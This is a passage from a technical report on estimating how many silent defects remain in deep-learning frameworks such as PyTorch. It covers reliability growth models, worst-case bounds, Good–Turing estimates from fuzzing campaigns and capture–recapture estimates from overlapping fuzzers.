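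Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013) ran this kind of test on real software in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models using defects data*. They took 38 sets of failure data, six from open-source projects. They fitted eight models to the first two thirds of each set and predicted the rest. They counted a forecast as good if its average deviation was below 10% and its error at the final point was within 10% of the actual number of defects. The Gompertz and Yamada exponential models predicted the open-source projects best. On industrial data, the Musa–Okumoto and inflection S-shaped models did best, but on only slightly more than half of the data sets.

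A 10% error in the total is far too large for a claim about how many faults remain. With a total of 120 in the supplier's series, a forecast that passed this test could put the total anywhere from 108 to 132. The supplier already knows of 104 faults, so the forecast could put the number remaining anywhere from 4 to 28.

The largest open-source comparison, by Mičko and colleagues, fitted nine models to 88 projects with 383,788 defects in total, but measured only how closely the curves matched the data. The Goel–Okumoto curve had an average R² of 0.935, and the best model, the log-logistic, averaged 0.979. Cumulative counts can only rise, so almost any rising curve scores well on this measure. The Goel–Okumoto curve was typically off by 234 defects, in projects that averaged about 4,400. Mičko and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of open-source projects in which the Weibull model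 had the best fit but the worst predictions. Some newer work still treats fit as the goal. *Modelling Open-Source Software Reliability Incorporating Swarm Intelligence-Based Techniques* (2024) compares search algorithms modelled on animal behaviour for fitting the Goel–Okumoto curve to Apache projects, and ranks them by squared error.

No published study seems to fit a growth model to PyTorch or TensorFlow and report its predictive error, so a supplier would have to produce that evidence itself. Littlewood (2005) said in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* that no growth model can be trusted in advance, but that there are ways to tell whether one is accurate in a particular case.

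### Code that keeps changing

Both classic models assume that a program changes only when someone removes a fault. Li, Wang and colleagues counted 59,555 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in PyTorch by 2023, and many of those added features. Version 2.0 introduced the compiler in March 2023. A curve fitted to earlier reports could have shown few faults remaining just before the compiler became a large new source of them. Between April 2024 and April 2025, according to Li and colleagues, 138 of the 296 issues that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority concerned the compiler.

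One response is to fit the model to each release separately, as Mičko and colleagues did for 29 releases. The code then stays nearly fixed, but each fit has little data. At the compiler study's pace of 116 silent bugs in two years, a release that was current for three months would yield about 15, too few to estimate two parameters with any precision.

The models also assume that every repair works and adds no new fault. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that a model can easily allow for repairs that do nothing, but that repairs that introduce a new fault are much harder to model. A bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. They argued that a team has to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing it fail before it can be confident in the repair, so each fix means building up some of that failure-free running time again.

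Even an accurate curve describes reliability only for the people who reported the bugs. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to apply a growth prediction from one environment of use to another. Most people who report compiler bugs do not train lane-detection networks, so a falling curve may mean that the compiler is improving for language models while its image-processing faults remain.

### Changes in search effort

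A falling report rate may also mean that people have stopped looking. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) describe two releases of a large commercial system in which almost all the faults found before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in operation. They thought the likely explanation was that some modules had been tested more, but they had no record of testing effort to confirm it.

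Fu, Ryu and Kim (2024) point out in *MuSRGM* that a change of testers or procedures can shift the detection rate abruptly and make a model's predictions inaccurate. In the supplier's series, doubling the effort in year 5 would yield about ten discoveries instead of six. After 11 in year 4, the decline would seem to have almost stopped, and a supplier measuring exposure in calendar years would raise its estimate of *a*. If effort halved, the supplier would underestimate *a*, which is the more dangerous error.

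AI tools have made such changes larger. Li and colleagues used a language model to alter existing compiler tests and found 23 new correctness bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed. This one project found about as many bugs as an average five months of their earlier two-year collection. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents another fuzzer built on language models, which found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, 74% of them more than three years old. Neither study measured the effect on PyTorch's overall rate of reports. If 31 such bugs had entered the supplier's series in year 5, the total found would have been 135, more than the growth model's estimate of 120 for all the bugs that had ever existed.

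A better search tool can thus speed up bug discovery and also find defects that the earlier reporters could hardly have noticed. Those defects did not affect the shape of the earlier curve.

### Faults of very different sizes

The classic models assume that every fault is equally likely to be detected. Adams's data, the source of the 5,000-year faults mentioned earlier, show that this assumption can be very wrong. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that a third of the faults were of this kind, and Littlewood put the share at more than 60% in 2005. With either figure, a small proportion of the hidden faults causes most of the failures, as Fenton and Neil note.

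Testing therefore has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units of running time, it was 1,054 units. Running time had grown nearly 12-fold but the estimate less than fourfold, because the faults that caused failures most often had been removed first.

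A growth model can also fit the data almost perfectly yet badly underestimate the remaining faults when those faults vary in size, meaning the rate at which each comes to light. If a compiler had 100 faults that each came to light at a rate of 0.6 a year and 100 that did so at 0.01 a year, its users would find about 46, 26, 15 and 8 faults over four years. A Goel–Okumoto curve with a total of about 106 passes within half a fault of every point, which gives an estimate of 11 remaining faults when the true number is 105.

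For ordinary software this error is often tolerable. The model predicts about six failures a year, and the true figure is also about six, because the 96 slow faults still in the compiler together cause only one a year. A model that estimates the number of faults poorly can still predict the failure rate well, at least for the near future.

### Failures that nobody notices

That comfort is justified only if slow discovery means rare failure. But *Good enough reliability models* (2024), a Shape of Code blog post, points out that users experience an active fault only if it produces a visible change. A silent defect may be active every day but rarely visible.

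Suppose the 100 slow faults in the imaginary compiler each cause 0.6 failures a year, as many as the other faults do, but people notice only one in 60 of the slow faults' failures. Each slow fault is still noticed at a rate of 0.01 a year, so the reports are the same.

| | Slow faults are rarely active | Slow faults are rarely noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports in years 1 to 4 | 46, 26, 15, 8 | 46, 26, 15, 8 |
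| Faults the model expects to remain | 11 | 11 |
| Faults that do remain | 105 | 105 |
| Failures per year the model predicts | 6 | 6 |
| Failures per year that occur | 6 | 63 |

No analysis of the reports can tell the two cases apart. Testing the model on a held-back year cannot do so either, because that year also contains only what people noticed, and the model will predict it well in both cases. The growth model forecasts bug reports, so to estimate the number of silent failures, the supplier also needs to know the noticing fraction d from the previous section, specifically its value for defects that people have not found.

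### Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield describe a way to use reliability growth without fitting a curve. They assume only that the software started with N faults, the pattern of use is stable, repairing one fault does not affect the others, and people correct each fault the first time it causes a failure. The faults may be of any size.

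Take one fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per run. It gets through t runs without causing any with probability e^(−λt). If it does cause one, someone removes it. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after t runs is therefore

λ·e^(−λt).

A fault with a high λ has almost certainly gone by then, and one with a low λ does little harm even if it is still there. The worst case lies in between. Differentiating with respect to λ gives (1 − λt)e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. The contribution is then 1/(e·t), and no fault can exceed it. For N faults the expected failure rate is at most

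N/(e·t).

With 100 faults and 10,000 runs, Bishop and Bloomfield's bound is 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.004 failures per run. The zero-failure formula 3/n gives 0.0003 after 10,000 runs without a failure. The first bound is looser when there are more than about eight faults, but it holds however many failures occurred, provided that people noticed and repaired the faults behind them.

It is also a bound on the average failure rate, as Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) explain in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*. A single fault with λ = 1/t has a 37% chance of remaining, which gives a failure rate of 1/t, and a 63% chance of being gone, which gives a rate of zero. If all 100 faults had that λ, about 37 would remain on average, but 46 would not be surprising. The failure rate would then be 0.0046 per run.

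The bound held fairly well on real data. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most times to failure were longer than the bound, and the only one far below it came from a faulty correction. For a Brazilian telephone switch, Bishop and Bloomfield assumed 50% more faults than had already been found. The switch was sometimes more than ten times as reliable as the bound required. Its reliability dropped again after long use, apparently because new sites with different configurations activated new faults.

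If the faults' failure rates vary widely, the bound is too pessimistic. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) argues that a fault's failure rate is the product of many branching probabilities in a program, so the logarithms of the rates should follow a normal distribution. Adams's IBM data fit this pattern. If σ is the standard deviation of that distribution, the bound becomes N/(√(2π)·σ·t). For several IBM products, σ was between 2.5 and 3.5. With σ = 3, the supplier's bound falls from about 0.004 to 0.0013.

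### How unnoticed failures loosen the bound

Suppose people notice a failure only with probability d. A fault then gets through t runs undetected with probability e^(−dλt), the worst value of λ becomes 1/(d·t), and the bound becomes

N/(e·d·t).

Bishop and Bloomfield reach an equivalent result for faults that are hard to diagnose. If each fault must cause k failures before someone corrects it, the bound grows k-fold. When users notice a fraction d of failures, it takes 1/d failures on average for someone to notice one, so k averages 1/d. In the example, d = 0.1 raises the bound to 0.037 per run and d = 0.01 raises it to 0.37. The bound therefore depends on the product d·t, the number of runs in which somebody would have noticed a failure. A million runs by users who notice one failure in 10,000 give no better a bound than 100 carefully checked runs.

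An average value of d is not safe to use here. Suppose people would notice every failure caused by 90 of the faults but only one in 1,000 failures caused by the other ten. The average is then 0.9, which gives a bound of only 0.004. Calculating a bound for each fault and adding them up gives 0.003 for the first 90 and 0.37 for the other ten. The defects that are hardest to notice account for almost all of the total, and there is no bound for a defect that nobody could notice.

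New code causes a similar problem. Bishop and Bloomfield show that the same formula applies to a fault introduced later, with its own, shorter exposure, so its late arrival hardly matters in the long run. But users of a framework upgrade before then. Suppose a release adds 20 faults to the 100 old ones and has been run 500 times. The new faults contribute up to 20/(2.718 × 500), or 0.015 per run, four times as much as all the old ones, even if d = 1. For a fault that only the supplier's own unusual layer can trigger, t is zero however popular the framework is.

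### What is left for silent defects

Calculating the bound requires a value for N, which a fitted growth curve cannot supply, as the imaginary compiler showed. Rules of thumb based on code size are very loose. Littlewood reports that safety-critical industries regard one fault per thousand lines as first class and that commercial software has around 30. A framework of a million lines would then have between 1,000 and 30,000 faults. If a quarter are silent, as in the four-framework study that Wen and colleagues cite, N is between 250 and 7,500. After 10,000 runs in which people notice every failure, the bound is between 0.009 and 0.28 per run. With d = 0.1, the upper figure exceeds one and is therefore uninformative. A quarter may also be too low, because that share comes from bugs people had already found and fixed.

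The aviation standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from defect detection rates because, in the words Daniels and Tudor quote, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". That still seems true for silent defects in a framework. An assessor should not accept "16 remain" as a statement about hidden defects, however well the curve fits the reports. The curve can still help somewhat with planning, for instance in deciding how many staff will be needed to review new reports. It can also provide evidence against a tool. If reports of silent defects in the supplier's chosen version are not slowing down, any claim that few remain needs very strong evidence from other sources.

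Bishop and Bloomfield show that if the expected number of faults N is below one, the chance that there are none is at least 1 − N. A supplier that uses few operations and can justify an expected number of 0.1 silent defects among them may therefore claim at least a 90% chance that its project cannot trigger any, whatever the value of d. It would have to justify that number with evidence about those operations, such as independent checks of each one.

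## Estimating what a fuzzing campaign has not found

A growth model requires knowing how much people have used the software, and nobody knows this for PyTorch. A fuzzing campaign avoids this problem because the fuzzer counts every input it generates and can record what each one did. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) shows how to use that record to estimate the probability that the next input will reveal something new.

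### Testing as species discovery

Böhme took the method from ecology. An ecologist who traps insects in a rain forest never catches every species, but the catch gives some idea of how many are missing. There are probably few others if every species in the traps appears dozens of times, but many more if hundreds appear only once. In Böhme's version, each test input corresponds to an insect, and a species is any distinct behaviour that an analysis tool can recognise, such as a path through the program's code or a type of bug.

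The discovery probability is the chance that the next generated test input reveals something not seen before. Alan Turing devised an estimator for it while breaking Enigma codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it. If f₁ is the number of species that have turned up exactly once (the singletons) and n is the number of inputs, the Good–Turing estimate of the discovery probability U is

U ≈ f₁/n.

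To see why, suppose that every input has the same probability pᵢ of belonging to species i and that the inputs are independent. Species i is still missing after n inputs with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and the next input then reveals it with probability pᵢ. Adding up over all species, the expected discovery probability is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The chance that species i turns up exactly once in n inputs is n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because its one appearance could be at any of n positions. The expected number of singletons, divided by n, is therefore

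Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, which is almost one for a rare species. The tester does not need to know the probabilities or the number of species.

Suppose a fuzzer runs a million inputs and finds several types of bug, five of which turn up only once. The estimated probability that the next input reveals a new type is then 5/1,000,000, so finding one should take about 200,000 more inputs. This estimate is rough, because a repeat of the campaign could easily find two or nine types that turn up only once.

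The estimate also depends on what the team counts as a type. If all five singletons share a cause and the team counts by cause, that cause has appeared five times, no singletons remain, and the estimate falls from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to zero, even though the software has not changed. The team therefore needs to define a type before it starts counting.

A campaign that finds no bugs has no singleton bugs, so an estimate based on bugs would be zero, which is unjustified. Böhme counts paths instead. The first input to expose a bug would be a new species even if it followed a familiar path, because no earlier input combined that path with a bug. The chance of a new species is therefore at least as high as the chance of a first bug, so f₁/n, calculated from the paths, estimates an upper bound on the chance of a first bug.

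When no bug has appeared and there are more than three singleton paths, the zero-failure bound of 3/n from earlier in this report is lower than the Good–Turing estimate. Good–Turing is more useful after a campaign has found bugs, when 3/n no longer applies, and for judging how much behaviour the fuzzer has yet to explore.

### The path-discovery experiment

Testers need such estimates to decide when to stop. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting a company whose fuzzer is used in the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was required or how much remaining risk was acceptable, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

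To show what the statistics could add, Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, for a week on the image library libjpeg-turbo. The tool AddressSanitizer checked every run for memory errors.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs generated | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated discovery probability | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Inputs expected before the next new path | 142,000 | 1.3 million |
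| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

AFL normally displays the number of paths found and the time since the last new one, but not an estimate of how many are missing. The time since the last new path is a poor guide because the discovery rate it implies can change by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds. The Good–Turing estimate fell much more smoothly.

The last row of the table uses a different formula, Chao1, which estimates the number of missing species as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. After 12 hours f₂ was 70, which gave an estimate of about 1,430 missing paths, but AFL found only about 450 more in the rest of the week. After 24 hours f₂ was 42 and the estimate was only about 107, but AFL went on to find about 300 more. The estimate thus went from about three times too high to about three times too low in 12 hours.

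The fuzzer found no crashes during the week. After 24 hours, the 3/n bound on the per-input chance of a detectable memory error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, about a thirtieth of the Good–Turing figure.

Böhme then ran AFL on six programs, ten times each, for 100 hours a run. For any one program, the ten estimates of the discovery probability were of the same order of magnitude. The estimate is therefore repeatable, but nobody could check whether it was correct because the true value was unknown. The estimated number of paths was easier to check, because it could be compared with the number AFL had found by the end. For most programs, it came within 10% of that number in the first 12 hours.

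The XML library libxml2 and libjpeg-turbo were exceptions. AFL had found an average of 7,656 paths in libxml2 after 100 hours, and 10,846 after Böhme extended the runs to 800 hours. In one of the ten libjpeg-turbo runs, the count levelled off at about 2,000 paths and then jumped to about 2,500 after some 65 hours. An engineer watching only that run might well have stopped on the second day and missed the increase.

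### Fuzzers that adapt

Such jumps happen because AFL changes its behaviour as it runs. When an input reaches new code, AFL saves it and creates further inputs by altering it slightly. A single input, such as one containing the exact marker a file format requires, can let later inputs reach a whole new region of the program. The probabilities pᵢ then change, but the derivation of f₁/n assumes they stay constant.

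This tends to make the estimate too low. The count of singletons covers the whole campaign, including the period when the fuzzer had little chance of reaching the new region. AFL also alters each saved input many times, and many of the altered inputs follow the same path, so a path soon stops being a singleton. Böhme expected this adaptive bias to fade as discoveries became rarer. Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially underestimate the true risk in adaptive campaigns, and they proposed two new classes of estimator to correct the bias.

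Other assumptions are also doubtful. One input usually reaches many pieces of code together. For instance, a test network with a new type of layer may run dozens of new branches at once. Lee and Böhme point out in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that an earlier estimator wrongly treats the pieces as independent. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) model a fuzzer in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* as a chain in which each input depends on the one before. In such a chain, the bug rate over a limited run can differ from the long-run rate.

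*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) explains why these estimators are hard to check on realistic software. They estimate the total amount of code a fuzzer could reach, and nobody knows the true total for any large real program. Earlier studies used small programs, or treated the coverage at which a campaign levelled off as the true total.

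Liyanage and colleagues plan to test 12 estimators on large artificial programs, built so that the reachable part is known. They propose a consistency check for 32 real programs. The estimators use the pieces of code that the fuzzer reached in each interval of a campaign. The length of the interval is arbitrary, so an estimate that changes much when the interval goes from 15 minutes to 60 is unreliable. The paper contains hypotheses but no results, so an assessor cannot cite it as evidence that the estimators work.

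A supplier that needs a defensible estimate can avoid adaptive bias by using a fuzzer that does not adapt. Such a fuzzer will probably find fewer bugs, so it makes sense to run an adaptive one as well, but to calculate the estimate only from the non-adaptive campaign.

### The largest discrepancy not yet seen

Numerical errors vary in size, so a supplier might also ask how far compiled and uncompiled results could differ on inputs the fuzzer has not tried. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, fits a curve to the largest values seen so far and extends it. In *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025) applied it to Java libraries. They measured differences in the number of instructions executed, which can leak a password to an attacker, rather than differences in numerical results.

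In the worked example, the largest difference in the first 3,226 inputs was 69 instructions. The fitted curve predicted a maximum of 73 over the next 20,000 inputs, with an interval from 48 to 99, and the actual maximum was 96. The forecast for the next 1,000 inputs was worse, since the actual maximum was 84 and the interval ended at 50. On larger libraries, the forecasts were 33% to 207% too high.

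The theory gives a firm limit only if the fitted curve has an end point, and it assumes independent inputs. A more basic problem for silent defects is that most of the observed differences would come from rounding, whereas a defect such as a transposed matrix can produce a difference of any size. A curve fitted to rounding errors might help a supplier choose a tolerance, but it cannot bound the effect of faulty code that no test has run.

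### The fuzzer's inputs and the project's inputs

Böhme states that the estimates hold only for the inputs a particular fuzzer can generate. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) notes that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach. Most fuzzers also leave the operating system and the hardware unchanged. A fuzzer for deep learning tools might call one function at a time on arrays of a few dozen numbers, whereas the lane-detection supplier trains a large network on camera images, perhaps on eight GPUs.

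A simple inequality shows how much this can matter. Let r be the largest ratio between how often the supplier's operational profile includes any kind of input and how often the fuzzer generates it. The chance that an input from the profile shows undiscovered behaviour is then at most

r × U.

If U is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the supplier uses one combination of layers 10,000 times as often as the fuzzer generates it, the bound is 0.05. If the fuzzer never generates that combination, r is infinite and there is no bound.

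U also applies to one generated test, while a project may depend on thousands of distinct operations and settings. If it depends on 2,000, each with a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the total for the project could be as high as 0.01.

Böhme's method allows a fuzzer to draw its inputs from the operational profile, as long as the fuzzer does not adapt. For its own network, the supplier could write a generator that varies the layer sizes, batch size, image size and numerical precision within the ranges its engineers might use. The ratio r would then be much smaller, but the supplier would have to run a new campaign whenever the project moved outside those ranges.

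### What the oracle can recognise

The estimates also cover only errors that the analysis tool can detect, and AddressSanitizer looks for memory errors. If libjpeg-turbo had decoded every image in the wrong colours, the campaign would have given the same estimate of 8 × 10⁻⁷. Similarly, a million calls to PyTorch without a crash are no evidence against silent defects.

The best evidence of how much existing oracles miss comes from TransFuzz, a fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues used to find 31 new silent bugs in PyTorch. It is based on the idea that functions that do similar things tend to have similar bugs. In a sample of 100 silent-bug reports, pairs of reports with similar functions and circumstances tended to need similar oracles (correlation 0.56).

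TransFuzz starts with 7,466 past PyTorch issues. A language model extracts the faulty function from each issue, along with the circumstances that triggered the bug and the check (oracle) that revealed it. The tool then ranks PyTorch's other functions by how closely their descriptions match the faulty function's. A language model writes test programs for the ten closest matches, adapting the circumstances and the oracle to each function. If a batch reveals a bug, TransFuzz tests the next ten and adds the functions most similar to the newly found faulty one. If not, it moves on to another past issue.

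Oracles written by a language model are often wrong, so TransFuzz examines every apparent bug. It records values while the test program runs, and a language model then checks whether the symptom matches the original bug, whether the oracle would also raise an alarm on a correct function, and whether the reasons for calling the original behaviour a bug still apply. For example, one past bug made compiled multiplication give different answers for a × b and b × a. TransFuzz transferred the test for this bug to a function that computes remainders, where the order of the two numbers is supposed to matter, and the second check rejected the alarm.

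The whole PyTorch campaign generated 35,909 test programs and cost $89 in language-model fees. Zhang and colleagues compared its oracles with those of three earlier tools, FUTURE, DFuzz and FuzzGPT:

| Type of silent bug | New bugs found by TransFuzz | Earlier tools with an oracle for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function does not work as expected | 14 | None |
| Wrong message | 7 | None |
| Wrong output | 4 | None |
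| Wrong gradient | 1 | FuzzGPT |
| CPU and GPU results differ | 1 | All three |
| Normal and compiled results differ | 1 | None |
| Normal and just-in-time (an older compiler) results differ | 1 | None |
| Wrong result after saving and reloading | 1 | None |
| Unnecessary slowness | 1 | None |

Zhang and colleagues write that the earlier tools together cover three of the nine types, but in their own comparison the tools cover only the two shown here. Either way, most types had no oracle. The usual method, comparing CPU and GPU results, would have missed 30 of the 31 bugs, and 23 had been in PyTorch for more than three years.

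Zhang and colleagues ran five earlier fuzzers on PyTorch 2.6 and, as far as each tool allowed, directed them at the functions in which TransFuzz had found bugs. Three found one silent bug each, all CPU–GPU differences, and the other two had no oracle for silent bugs. A discovery probability calculated from any of these campaigns could have been tiny while dozens of silent bugs remained in the functions under test.

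The figure of one silent bug in 31 is not a reliable estimate of the share that CPU–GPU comparison can detect. Developers had used that comparison for years and had presumably fixed many of the bugs it can find, so the remaining ones were mostly of other kinds. TransFuzz also looks for bugs that resemble past ones, so the bugs it finds are an unrepresentative sample of those left.

Many of the bugs are mild. Seven are wrong messages, which do not change a model, and one only wastes time. Two of the four wrong outputs come from functions that report whether the computer supports a certain feature. Several of the 14 bugs in the largest group involve setting random seeds in compiled code, which affects a run's repeatability more than its correctness. Fewer than 20 issue reports cover all 31 bugs, so some may share a cause.

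Only a few of the bugs clearly could corrupt the lane-detection network. They include wrong results from two addition functions, a component that changes when a user saves and reloads it, and a wrong gradient for hardswish, a function that some compact image networks apply after each layer.

### Errors in the oracle itself

An oracle that detects more kinds of bug also raises more false alarms. Even after its own checks, TransFuzz had a false positive rate of 28.58%, or about two false alarms for every five real bugs. Without those checks, the rate would have been far higher. On a test set in which 28% of the alarms were real, a language model that simply classified each alarm as real or false had a precision of 31%, barely better than accepting them all.

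One false alarm concerned gradients in a compiled attention layer, a standard component of language models. The gradients differed from those of the uncompiled version, and the case passed every automatic check. PyTorch's developers first gave it high priority, but after several rounds of discussion they decided that the difference was an acceptable effect of the compiler's optimizations. If the maintainers need that much discussion to classify one discrepancy, a supplier with hundreds cannot expect an exact count of bugs. A difference that PyTorch's developers accept may also be too large for a particular safety function, so the supplier would have to set its own limit.

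The checks also discard some real bugs. TransFuzz's validation model rejected about one in ten of them on the same test set. That figure excludes bugs for which the tool never wrote a suitable test. Zhang and colleagues used small language models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably find more bugs.

TransFuzz chooses its targets deliberately and changes them after each find, so its tests are not random draws from a fixed distribution. Treating the 31 bugs as singletons and dividing by 35,909 would therefore give a meaningless discovery probability (about 9 × 10⁻⁴). For the same reason, Böhme excludes fuzzers that aim every input at something new.

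The supplier's own generator, run without adaptation, could support a narrower claim. If five types of disagreement between compiled and uncompiled results, all larger than the chosen tolerance, turned up once each in a million generated networks, the chance that the next network shows a new type would be about 5 × 10⁻⁶. To draw any conclusion about corrupted releases, the supplier would also need the ratio r and the share of harmful changes that its comparison detects. The campaign's record contains neither, so the supplier has to work out r from its engineers' plans, and it can measure the detection share only on known faults.

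## Estimating undiscovered bugs from the overlap between fuzzers

A campaign with one fuzzer gives no information about bugs that the fuzzer cannot reach or recognise. Its results can be compared with those of a second fuzzer, built by different people on different principles. If both search the same compiler and find mostly the same bugs, there may be few others, but if they find completely different bugs, there are probably many more. Capture–recapture quantifies this by estimating the size of a hidden population from the overlap between independent samples. Ecologists use it to count animals, and software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed.

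### The estimators for two fuzzers

Suppose fuzzer A finds 20 silent bugs in a compiler, fuzzer B finds 15, and ten bugs are on both lists. A found ten of B's 15, or two thirds. If B's bugs are a fair sample of all the bugs, A finds about two thirds of all bugs, so its 20 imply a total of 30. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. With lists of n₁ and n₂ bugs and m bugs in common, the total is

N ≈ n₁·n₂/m.

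The two fuzzers have found 25 different bugs, so about five remain.

The formula breaks down when m is zero, and for small m it tends to give totals that are too high. Chapman's version corrects both problems:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

In the example, the estimator gives 29.5. When the two lists don't overlap, it gives (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) − 1, its maximum for lists of those lengths. If two fuzzers find three bugs each, the estimate therefore can't exceed 15, even if the compiler has thousands of bugs.

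### Chao's lower bound for several fuzzers

The Chao1 formula from the libjpeg-turbo experiment has a counterpart for several fuzzers. Here f₁ is the number of bugs that exactly one fuzzer found and f₂ the number that exactly two found. Suppose t fuzzers each have the same chance p of finding a given bug, though p may vary from bug to bug. They all miss the bug with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. Exactly one finds it with probability t·p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹, and exactly two with probability ½t(t − 1)·p²(1 − p)ᵗ⁻². Adding these up over all bugs and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected numbers satisfy

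undiscovered bugs ≥ ((t − 1)/t) × f₁²/(2f₂).

The two sides are equal if every bug is equally easy to find. If some bugs are harder to find than others, the true number is larger than the formula gives, so the formula is a lower bound. With many lists, the factor (t − 1)/t is close to one, so analysts often drop it.

The bound can fail because real fuzzers differ in strength. In the example with A and B, f₁ is 15 and f₂ is 10, so the formula gives 5.6 undiscovered bugs, while Lincoln–Petersen gives 5.

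### What happens when the assumptions fail

Lincoln–Petersen relies on three assumptions. The searches must be independent, so that B is no more or less likely to find a bug if A has found it. All bugs must be equally easy to find. The team must also correctly identify when two reports describe the same bug.

The second assumption is the least realistic. Suppose a compiler has 100 bugs, and each of two fuzzers has a 60% chance of finding each of the 30 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the 70 hard ones. Each fuzzer then finds about 21.5 bugs, with about 11 in common, which gives an estimated total of 42. Together they have found about 32 different bugs, so the team would expect about ten more, but 68 remain. The estimate is too low because both fuzzers find mostly easy bugs, which makes the overlap large even though they work independently on each bug.

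Specialisation has the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. If half of the 100 bugs involve memory and half involve arithmetic, and each fuzzer finds 40% of one kind and 5% of the other, they share only about two bugs and the estimate is about 250. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, report a similar case from their earlier work on mathematics textbooks. They had collected citations of theorems both by label and by name. Writers need only one or the other, so just 21.4% of the citations by label also turned up by name, which inflated the estimated total.

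| What goes wrong | Effect on the estimated total |
| --- | --- |
| Some bugs are easier than others for both fuzzers | Too low |
| The fuzzers share test inputs, generators or oracles | Too low |
| The fuzzers specialise in different kinds of bug | Too high |
| The team counts one bug as two | Too high |
| The team counts two bugs as one | Too low |
| One list contains false alarms | Too high |
| Neither fuzzer can find some of the bugs | Too low |

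Matching errors can greatly change the estimate. If the team recognises only five of the ten bugs that A and B share, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate doubles from 30 to 60. If it instead recognises all ten but wrongly merges two more pairs, the estimate falls to 25. The team would then count 23 different bugs and expect two undiscovered ones instead of five.

False alarms make a list longer without adding to the overlap, which inflates the estimate. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect on a very large computer-checked proof, for which they had a complete record of which definitions use which others. Of the uses found by a text search, 81.8% were correct. Combining the two lists gave an estimate 1.22 (1/0.818) times the true number. They point out that this follows from algebra whenever one list is complete and correct. By the same formula, a fuzzer with TransFuzz's false positive rate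 of 28.58% would inflate the estimate by a factor of 1.4 if the other list had no false alarms.

Silent bugs are particularly hard to match because they produce no error message or stack trace to compare. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, developed a method for cases where nobody can match the defects. Two inspectors examine many items and record only how many defects each finds in each item. If an item has more defects than usual by chance, both counts tend to be high. The mean number of defects per item is then approximately

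(mean of the first count × mean of the second count) / covariance of the counts.

Simulations used 100 items with an average of ten defects each, and two inspectors who found 40% and 70% of the defects. The estimates of the average number of defects per item had a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. A supplier could treat the modules of a compiler as the items. But the method assumes that every module has the same expected number of defects. If some modules are generally worse than others, the two inspectors' counts are more strongly correlated, and the estimate is too low.

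### Evaluations in software inspection and crowdtesting

Researchers can check an estimate only if they know the true number of defects. Takamatsu and colleagues describe two studies of inspections, and the true number was known in only one. Eick and colleagues, who introduced the method to software in 1992, applied it to 13 review sessions without knowing the true counts. Briand and colleagues put between 15 and 29 known defects back into each of four requirements documents before professionals inspected them. According to a later review, the most effective estimators for inspections were two of Chao's and one based on the jackknife, a general method for reducing bias.

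These estimators did much worse outside of inspections. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdtesting*, tried them on 218 tasks in which a Chinese company had paid online workers to test software. The workers had submitted 46,434 reports and found an average of 26 different bugs per task. The study used each method to decide, as the reports came in, when to end a task. One of Chao's estimators ended the typical task when the workers had found only half of the bugs. The jackknife ended the typical task so late that it saved only 6.5% of the reports. Simple Lincoln–Petersen did better than either. The best rule used no estimate and ended a task after about 20 reports in a row with nothing new. Under that rule, the workers found 91% of the bugs, and 49% of the reports were saved.

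Lincoln–Petersen also tended to underestimate the total number of bugs. When the researchers set the stopping point at 80% of its estimate, the workers had typically found only 65% of the bugs. All the methods had trouble with the 19 tasks in which discoveries stopped for a while and then resumed, as they did in one of Böhme's fuzzing runs.

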